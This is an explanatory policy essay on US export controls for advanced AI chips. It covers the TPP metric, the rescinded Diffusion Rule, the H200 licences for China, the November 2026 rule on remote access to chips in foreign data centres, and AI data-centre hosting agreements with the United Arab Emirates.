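MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations are most of what a chip does when it runs an AI model. The formula has a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the number of bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Regulators use whichever bit length gives the highest score and add up the scores of all the processing units on the chip.

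An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The hospital's server has eight of these chips, so its aggregate TPP is about 127,000.

Because TPP leaves out memory, it can understate how useful a chip is. When a model answers users' requests, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a licensing threshold of 2,400, but gave it a lot of fast memory. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume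 Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

### From lists of countries to limits on quantity

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections, called the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test. It added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not get round the rules with large numbers of smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, mainly so that the government could see where the chips were going. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) notes that applications for countries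 outside the arms embargo generally started from a presumption of approval.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips most of the world could buy. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Everyone else, including Poland, India and Singapore, was in the middle tier, where each country had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s, or about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

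Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Approved data-centre operators could apply for larger allowances of their own. The rule controlled some model weights as well as chips.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not formally rescind the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026, although some accounts, such as Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), report that the administration scrapped it in May 2025.

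The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into its own worldwide system, so during the eighteen months in between, some exporters thought BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement along with the rule. BIS told them in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring. BIS (2026) added that data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had.

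### H200 chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Trump argued that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

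BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits sit just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, at about 36,000. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

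- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise supply American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must check who its own customers are and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
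- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to be shipped there first to qualify. This also helps the government collect its share of the sales, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but the government can charge a tariff when the chips arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine the legal authority for taking a share of licensed sales. It also reports an objection from former officials, who say the United States used to refuse to trade security decisions for money or concessions.

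The payment fits awkwardly with either view of the sales. If the chips would strengthen China's military, taking 25% of the price does not prevent that. If the aim is to win customers from Chinese chipmakers, a charge that raises the price of American chips makes that harder.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. About 272,000 of these were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule added significant security requirements.

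The approvals came to at least 13.9 billion TPP, more than seventeen times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have put on Poland or India.

However, very few of the chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had started but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped them. The Chinese government may be part of the reason, since it promotes domestic chips and restricts foreign suppliers as Chinese companies catch up.

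### Five more countries, and an exception for American companies

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries for which suppliers need licences. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries to China. A supplier does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but it must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

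The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders is also gone. The Malaysian hospital's order of eight chips would have been far below the exception's limit of about 1,700, but it now needs a licence.

The United Arab Emirates gets different treatment, although it too is a hub for chips and data centres. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve the applications. Shipments need no licence if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved organisations. The difference probably reflects the Emirates' political agreement with Washington at least as much as the risk of diversion.

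The five countries had little formal say. BIS released the rule on 16 November, put it into force three days later, and then allowed 60 days for comments. US law lets BIS skip advance consultation on export rules. By comparison, the UN Watercourses Convention normally gives a dam-builder's neighbours six months to respond to the plans. BIS gave suppliers 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. Malaysia and Thailand had some informal warning because a draft rule aimed at them had leaked in July 2025, as The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* reported.

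The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS has also said that it may impose import restrictions or a worse export-control status on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports.

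### Have the licences limited China's computing power?

Most of the lawmakers who deal with the controls support them. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In January 2026 his committee voted 42–2 for his bill to require licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The supporters' argument holds only if Chinese companies cannot easily get comparable computing power elsewhere.

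As of early 2026, Chinese companies probably could not get enough AI chips from Chinese factories. Tom's Hardware reported in July 2025 that SMIC would make only about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. The SMIC estimate is old and assumes the same output as the year before. Still, Washington approved more than four times as many H200s and MI325Xs in six months, and each is more powerful than an Ascend 910B. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest a shortage, although some companies may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to get only some of them.

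Critics think that refusing to sell will end the shortage sooner by guaranteeing Huawei a home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that larger sales to China would benefit the United States. Selling would also keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which they still prefer. Others often reply that China's government will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. If so, selling chips would create little lasting dependence and would add to China's computing power in the meantime. Moolenaar also disputed the evidence that Huawei was catching up, writing that its reported gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

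The reply seems more convincing for the next few years than for the next ten, because controls can raise the rewards for Chinese chipmakers even if they didn't create the policy. The H200 sales could have been a test, but too few chips arrived to reduce demand for Huawei's products or strengthen China's military much.

Moolenaar had earlier proposed a compromise in which the United States would allow exports of chips only slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity, and would raise the limit as China improved. American companies would keep some of the market, and Chinese buyers would not gain chips far better than those they could get at home. However, if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, even imports no better than their own would increase the country's total computing power. Moolenaar made a similar point in December 2025, when he wrote that total computing power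 mattered more than the efficiency of each chip. His proposal would therefore need to limit the quantity of chips as well as their quality.

Renting is a larger weakness in the case for licensing, because a Chinese company that cannot import a chip can use one in a data centre abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import. Such a post is weaker evidence than the institute's estimate. If both are roughly right, licences have made computing power scarcer and less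 convenient in China but have not kept the best chips from its leading developers.

Supporters conclude that the government should restrict rentals too, as BIS did in November 2026. Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that such limits would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). That could happen if foreign data centres installed Chinese chips instead. The shortage of Chinese chips makes this unlikely on a large scale for now, but the risk will grow as Chinese production increases.

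### The cost to other countries

According to a Financial Times report summarised in Exame's *Nvidia suspende envio de servidores de IA a 4 países* (2026), Nvidia told its manufacturing partners within days of the new rule to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that their orders could not be shipped. One person familiar with the halt said it would last only until the US government explained how to get licences. A company can therefore stop supplying several countries before officials have refused any licence application.

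The halt affected buyers whether or not they had done anything wrong. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reported an industry executive's complaint that cloud companies had received little guidance on how to apply for licences. Banks stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That deal was close to what the rule was meant to prevent, but a data centre with only Malaysian customers faced the same wait for servers.

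The rule can also disrupt companies in friendly countries that have no part in these sales. It requires chip factories worldwide to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips for a designer that the United States has not approved or authorised. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify for authorisation, so those without approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

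American cloud companies may gain because they can still bring chips into the five countries without a destination licence, while their local competitors have to apply and wait. A Malaysian hospital that cannot get its server could rent the same chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but its access would be less secure.

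## Rules on renting computing power across borders

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad, just as a Malaysian hospital can. The chips stay where they are, while the customer sends a program and data over the network and gets back results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical information sent abroad, so they did not cover this remote use.

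The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies to chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it did not expressly cover chips that a foreign data centre owns and a Chinese company only uses. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but Chinese companies that could rent chips openly had little reason to smuggle them.

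Some of the deals were large. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using much of a stock of about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan. The Japanese company Datasection owned the chips, and Tencent rented them through an intermediary. The 15,000 chips together have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta owned by an Indonesian telecoms company. Both arrangements appeared to be legal at the time.

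### The licence duty in section 744.24

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, added section 744.24 to the export regulations. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual statement as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

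A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a restricted company. As in the chip licences, a restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. It can also require a particular company to get a licence by sending it an is-informed letter.

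The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan imports chips for Japanese customers and later gives a restricted company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Whoever has the chips at that point needs a licence, even if they did not import them. The rule does not exempt foreign data centres run by American companies.

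According to National Law Review's figures, the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Tencent's reported access in Japan could have been up to 45 times as large. The threshold is tiny compared with what the leading developers use, but it still allows a smaller developer to do substantial work. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its December 2024 model, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer with 758 H100s could repeat that run in about five months, not counting the experiments that preceded it.

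Because TPP measures speed, the rule doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the threshold. One that rents 750 for two years is under it, although it could repeat DeepSeek's run more than four times. A limit on total chip-hours would more closely track what a customer can train, but it would be harder to apply when a supplier ships the chips, since nobody knows at that point how long each customer will rent them.

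### Eight hundred chips at two sites

Suppose a games company in Singapore has a parent company in Shenzhen. It rents 500 H100s in Osaka and 300 in Tokyo from the same Japanese cloud company. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the sum is:

- Osaka: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000
- Tokyo: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600
- Both sites: 12,665,600

Neither site reaches 12 million alone, but the rule adds up access across linked data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If the cloud company runs Osaka and Tokyo this way, the rental is over the threshold and the licence duty applies. The duty does not apply if the company runs them as separate businesses with separate machines. Operators therefore have a reason to keep restricted customers on dedicated sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider it.

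The customer's location makes no difference, because the rule depends on ownership and the customer's ultimate owner is in Shenzhen. Using an intermediary may not avoid the rule either. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also applies when an unrestricted customer uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company, to take part in training one, or to provide the company with one. The Shenzhen company therefore could not avoid the rule by paying a Japanese developer to rent the 800 chips and do the training. The third case, providing a model, is harder to apply. If the developer runs one model for thousands of customers, including the Shenzhen company, it is difficult to say how much of the computing power is "for" that company.

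Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together rentals by separate restricted companies. If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each, that might count as one rental of 12.7 million TPP or two of 6.3 million. A cautious operator will probably assume the larger figure.

BIS says the 2023 rule, which is still in force, already required a licence in some of these cases. On its reading, a supplier sends chips "for" a restricted company if that company will be the exclusive or primary remote user, which means using more than half of a data centre's computing power. This older test depends on the customer's share of the computing power and has no minimum size, while the new one depends on the amount, so a rental can meet one test without meeting the other.

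| What a restricted company rents | Over 12 million TPP (new test)? | Over half of the data centre (older test)? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s across two linked sites with 10,000 in all | Yes | No |
| 400 H100s in a data centre with 600 | No | Yes |
| 15,000 B200s that fill a data centre | Yes | Yes |
| 400 H100s from each of two unconnected companies with 5,000 each | No | No |

### What suppliers have to ask

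Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts. Section 744.24 also requires a company that ships servers to a foreign data centre to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

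If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence. A data centre that keeps poor records could therefore lose its supply of chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

Nvidia or a server maker puts these questions to the cloud company, which puts them to the developers who rent from it, and a developer may have to put them to its own customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to find out what customers will use the chips for, ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It also suggests that lenders make breaches of the export rules a ground for default. Although it rents only eight chips, the Malaysian hospital might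 then have to disclose its owners and give the cloud company a new ground for cutting it off. The cloud company has to ask every customer because it cannot identify the restricted companies without the answers.

According to National Law Review, section 744.24 does not by its terms apply to chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have not left the country. The games company could therefore rent its 800 H100s in Ohio without triggering the new duty. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing that rule.

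### Existing contracts and recommendation systems

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still pending with BIS on that date is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the threshold of 12 million TPP.

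It is also unclear what an operator would violate by missing the deadline. If it ships nothing, takes no new customers and changes nothing, there may be no transfer for a licence to authorise. WilmerHale note that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule does warn that such data centres may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's real sanction is to refuse them more chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to add or replace machines, but less so to one that plans to run its present ones until they wear out.

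Access that a restricted company uses only for a commercial recommender system needs no licence, provided the supplier reports it to BIS. Recommender systems choose, for example, which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. They may rank, filter or suggest things, but may not generate text, images, software or other new content. BIS reasons that making recommendations does not threaten national security the way training advanced models does.

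This exception could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. But it requires exclusive use, and the same chips can also train a language model, so someone has to check what the chips are running. That is much harder than checking who owns the customer. The legal text is not entirely settled either. Katten point out that the rule's preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the rule itself exempts them.

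### Does BIS have the authority?

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS advised the industry that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It reached this conclusion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", in a passage quoted by WilmerHale.

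BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Because BIS supported the bill, opponents of the new rule can question whether it already had the power.

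Section 744.24 is best understood as regulating chips rather than the computing service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods according to their end use. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the supplier knows that they will go into a missile or a nuclear weapon. Shipping chips to a data centre that will train models for a restricted company fits the same pattern. The Act also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, and does not require the item to move. On this view, the 2009 advice is still correct because renting out a chip is not an export, but the chip's owner may need permission for what it does with the chip. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls.

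This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that have been in a data centre for years. When the operator signs up a new customer, the same company still runs the same machines, so it is hard to call this a change of end use rather than the sale of a service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as extending export controls to services provided through the use of items, and a court might see it the same way.

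The most doubtful part is BIS's claim in the preamble that the 2023 rule has always covered chips for data centres whose main remote user is a restricted company. BIS also advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. If BIS is right, suppliers of Datasection's chips may have needed a licence, depending on how much of the data centre Tencent was going to use and what the suppliers knew. Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable. In BIS's favour, the 2023 rule dealt with why someone ships a chip, which the 2009 advice did not address. But BIS let a large rental business grow for three years without clearly stating this reading, so a company facing a penalty could reasonably say it had no fair warning.

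A court may not settle soon whether BIS has this authority. Under the 2018 Act, most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency's rules do not apply to BIS, and companies that need export licences are reluctant to sue the office that issues them. For now, most suppliers will probably have to act as if BIS has the authority.

### Cloud companies as regulators

Some researchers see renting as an opportunity for governments as well as a loophole. Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that computing providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They gave providers four roles:

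- *Securing.* The provider protects its machines, and the models that customers keep on them, from theft and sabotage.
- *Record keeping.* It keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing power they use, and passes some of this to the government when the law requires it.
- *Verifying.* It checks what customers say about their work, for example that their chips only run a recommender system.
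- *Enforcing.* It limits or ends service to a customer that breaks the rules.

Section 744.24 relies mainly on records. It also requires some verification, most clearly for the recommender exception, and leaves much of the enforcement to contracts between data centres and their customers.

Renting can also give a government more control than selling chips, which can't be recalled after delivery. A provider can still cut off a customer, and one under American authority could also see how many chips each Chinese customer was using and reduce the number. A government that wants to sell computing power to a rival but keep the option of stopping might therefore prefer rentals. American policy slightly favors them. Most sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial, according to Katten, while rentals above the threshold get case-by-case review.

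However, the power to stop a rental is much less useful once the customer has copied the weights. If a restricted company rents 5,000 H100s for three months, trains a model and downloads it, cutting the company off in the fourth month prevents further training on those machines but doesn't take back the model. Cutting off a customer that rents chips to run a model for its users is much more effective, at least until the customer finds other chips. The case for renting chips rather than selling them is therefore stronger for running models than for training them, although the rule focuses on the risks of both.

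### Privacy, split accounts and other suppliers

Giving providers these roles raises a privacy concern, since a cloud company that inspects its customers' work could read patient records or steal a competitor's model. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can learn much without looking at the data. Billing records already show how many chips a job used and for how long, which is enough to estimate its total computing power. Other signs, such as how heavily the chips communicate with one another, can help distinguish training from inference.

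The checks on identity and ownership are more intrusive in practice. Under section 744.24, information about a data centre's customers can pass to a chip supplier and then to a foreign government. The supplier may have commercial uses for this information, and a country's health ministry may not want the US government to know which of its institutions are buying computing power. Passing on only a certificate that the checks took place would protect customers better, but would make it harder for the supplier to show that it had obtained sufficient information.

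Split accounts are a more direct threat to the rule. The games company could rent 400 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, as in the last row of the table. Each would be providing only 6.3 million TPP, so neither would have to tell BIS. A company willing to lie could also open accounts through front companies whose real owners are hard to trace. Better sharing of records between providers would help against the first tactic but worsen the privacy problem.

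The threshold is likely to restrict large training runs more than anything else, because they are hard to split. The chips in a large run constantly exchange results, so dividing it between two unconnected data centres slows it down and makes it harder to manage. Answering users' requests is easy to split because each copy of the model can work alone. Many small experiments can also be split easily.

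Customers could also move to suppliers outside the United States, but for now section 744.24 would still cover many of them. A cloud company in Japan or the Gulf usually runs on Nvidia chips, and the section applies to those chips wherever they are, even when a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts normally falls outside US export law, but a supplier that knows about the restricted use cannot rely on this exception. To avoid US export law entirely, a customer needs a data centre with chips that American rules cannot control, and those are still scarce.

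BIS's ability to enforce the rule abroad is more limited. It can refuse further chips to a Japanese operator, but it cannot disconnect a customer from the data centre itself, and it may never find out about a rental that the operator hides. Its influence depends on the operator wanting more American chips. If Chinese chips become plentiful abroad, the operators with the most restricted customers will have the strongest reason to switch.

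## Agreements to host AI data centres abroad

A state that doesn't want to rent computing power in another country can bring foreign chips onto its own territory. The exporting state usually wants promises in return, because it cannot recall the chips. A hosting agreement places chips or model weights in another country under agreed conditions. It usually consists of several documents, often including a framework between governments, export licences and company contracts.

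### Four ways to divide a data centre

A data centre in Abu Dhabi might contain an American company's chips in an Emirati company's building. The parties have to agree on who runs the machines, who chooses the customers, whose law applies, who may inspect the site and what happens if someone breaks the terms. Many projects combine elements of different arrangements.

| | Foreign cloud company's site | National company with imported chips | Sovereign cloud | Data embassy |
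|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | The foreign company | The national company | A local company or a separate local subsidiary | The sending state or its contractor |
| Who runs the site? | The foreign company | The national company, often with foreign help | Local staff, usually with foreign software | The sending state or its contractor, in the host's country |
| Who chooses the customers? | The foreign company, within both states' rules | The national company, within the export conditions | The local operator | The sending state, often the only user |
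| Whose law applies? | The host's to the site; the home state's to the company | The host's, plus export rules that follow the chips | The host's, plus the home state's if there is a foreign parent | Largely the sending state's, by treaty |
| Who can inspect? | The host's authorities and the company's auditors | The host's authorities, and the exporter's if the host agrees | The host's authorities | Only people the sending state admits |
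| What can follow a breach? | The company stops the service, or the host withdraws permits | The exporter refuses more chips | The software supplier stops updates | The two states negotiate or end the treaty |

A sovereign cloud keeps data, staff and management inside one country. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software this way in France. Customers can often hold their own encryption keys, the secret numbers that unlock stored data, so anyone who obtains only the files cannot read them.

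Encryption keys protect data less while a chip is processing it, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt the data first. Confidential computing addresses this by processing data in a sealed-off part of the machine. By April 2026 at least two American cloud companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), but the extra cost can be too high for some buyers. Neither method keeps a service running if the foreign supplier stops maintaining the software.

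A data embassy also gives the sending state legal protection. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a government data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without Estonia's permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign states have data centres in the kingdom under their own laws. The host still controls the electricity and the roads, so the sending state has to trust it to honour the agreement.

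Estonia stored copies of data abroad so that its government could keep working after an attack at home. In contrast, the United Arab Emirates' data residency rules limited the copies of some data that customers could keep in other countries. CNAS reports that banks and payment services suffered severe outages when Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE in March 2026.

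### What the United Arab Emirates promised

The Emirati arrangements began in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. American officials worried that G42 would pass technology to China, so the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to secure its sites, screen its customers and follow American export rules. It also said it would phase out Chinese equipment.

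Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Microsoft could impose financial penalties if G42 breached their agreement, and enforce them through arbitration in London. Washington would then not need to persuade the UAE government to punish a company that the Emirati president's brother controls. But Microsoft has a conflict of interest as an enforcer, because it owns part of G42 and would lose business in a dispute.

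The US and UAE governments agreed on a wider framework in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a one-gigawatt data centre. G42 is building this first phase, called Stargate UAE, and the plan was for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it.

In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The White House said the American data centres would be at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. When BIS eased its rules in July 2026, it described more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment as if it had already been made, but Semafor's *UAE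 wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* calls it a pledge.

Cutting AI ties with China is harder to define for model weights than for equipment. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists the Emirates among the countries with government-backed projects based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen without dealing with Alibaba, so using it may not break the promise to cut ties. A ban on Chinese partners therefore leaves some Chinese technology in place.

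For the first year, suppliers needed individual licences, which could take months. BIS relaxed this in July 2026, after the Emirates had joined the American war against Iran. According to Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients can now get advanced chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not companies that the state owns.
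- G42 and its cloud business, Core42.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries.

A health ministry could therefore freely import a server for its own use, while a state-owned hospital company would need a licence or its own place on the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 chip rule kept the exception for listed organisations.

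G42 and Core42 have a weaker position than the American companies because their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again. BIS doesn't define what becoming an American company means, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The Emirates might then keep G42's access to chips by giving up majority ownership of the company, even though the project is supposed to make the country more independent.

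The arrangement may also depend heavily on the current American administration. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, but the White House denies that it is one. A later administration could reverse the July rule as quickly as BIS introduced it.

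### How much capacity is real?

Headline figures for AI computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates combine what is planned, what has been permitted and what is already running. A recent Nvidia chip uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so one gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips.

| Stage | Project or permission | Approximate power |
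|---|---|---|
| Announced | Full AI campus | 5,000 megawatts |
| Under construction | Stargate UAE | 1,000 megawatts, with the first 200 due by the end of 2026 |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for G42 (November 2025) | 70 megawatts |
| Operating | Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 8 megawatts |

G42's licence covered about a third of the chips needed to fill Stargate's first 200 megawatts. Its American partners could bring in more under their own licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had chips in the country equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s. It had also received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. The A100 is an older model, about a third as fast as an H100. Licensed chips may not arrive, as the H200 approvals for China showed.

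Since July 2026, electricity and the war have mattered more for the approved companies than licences. The full campus would increase the country's electricity consumption by about a quarter, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State-backed companies are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres, as well as solar panels with batteries that should supply another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

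The Iran war led Emirati officials to rethink the single campus. Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that it would probably become a network of smaller sites, and that officials were considering building some of them underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Smaller sites are harder to destroy all at once, but each needs its own grid connection and cooling, and splitting a large training run between them can slow it down. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, an executive at a state-owned AI company said in October that work on Stargate had never stopped and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. Everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

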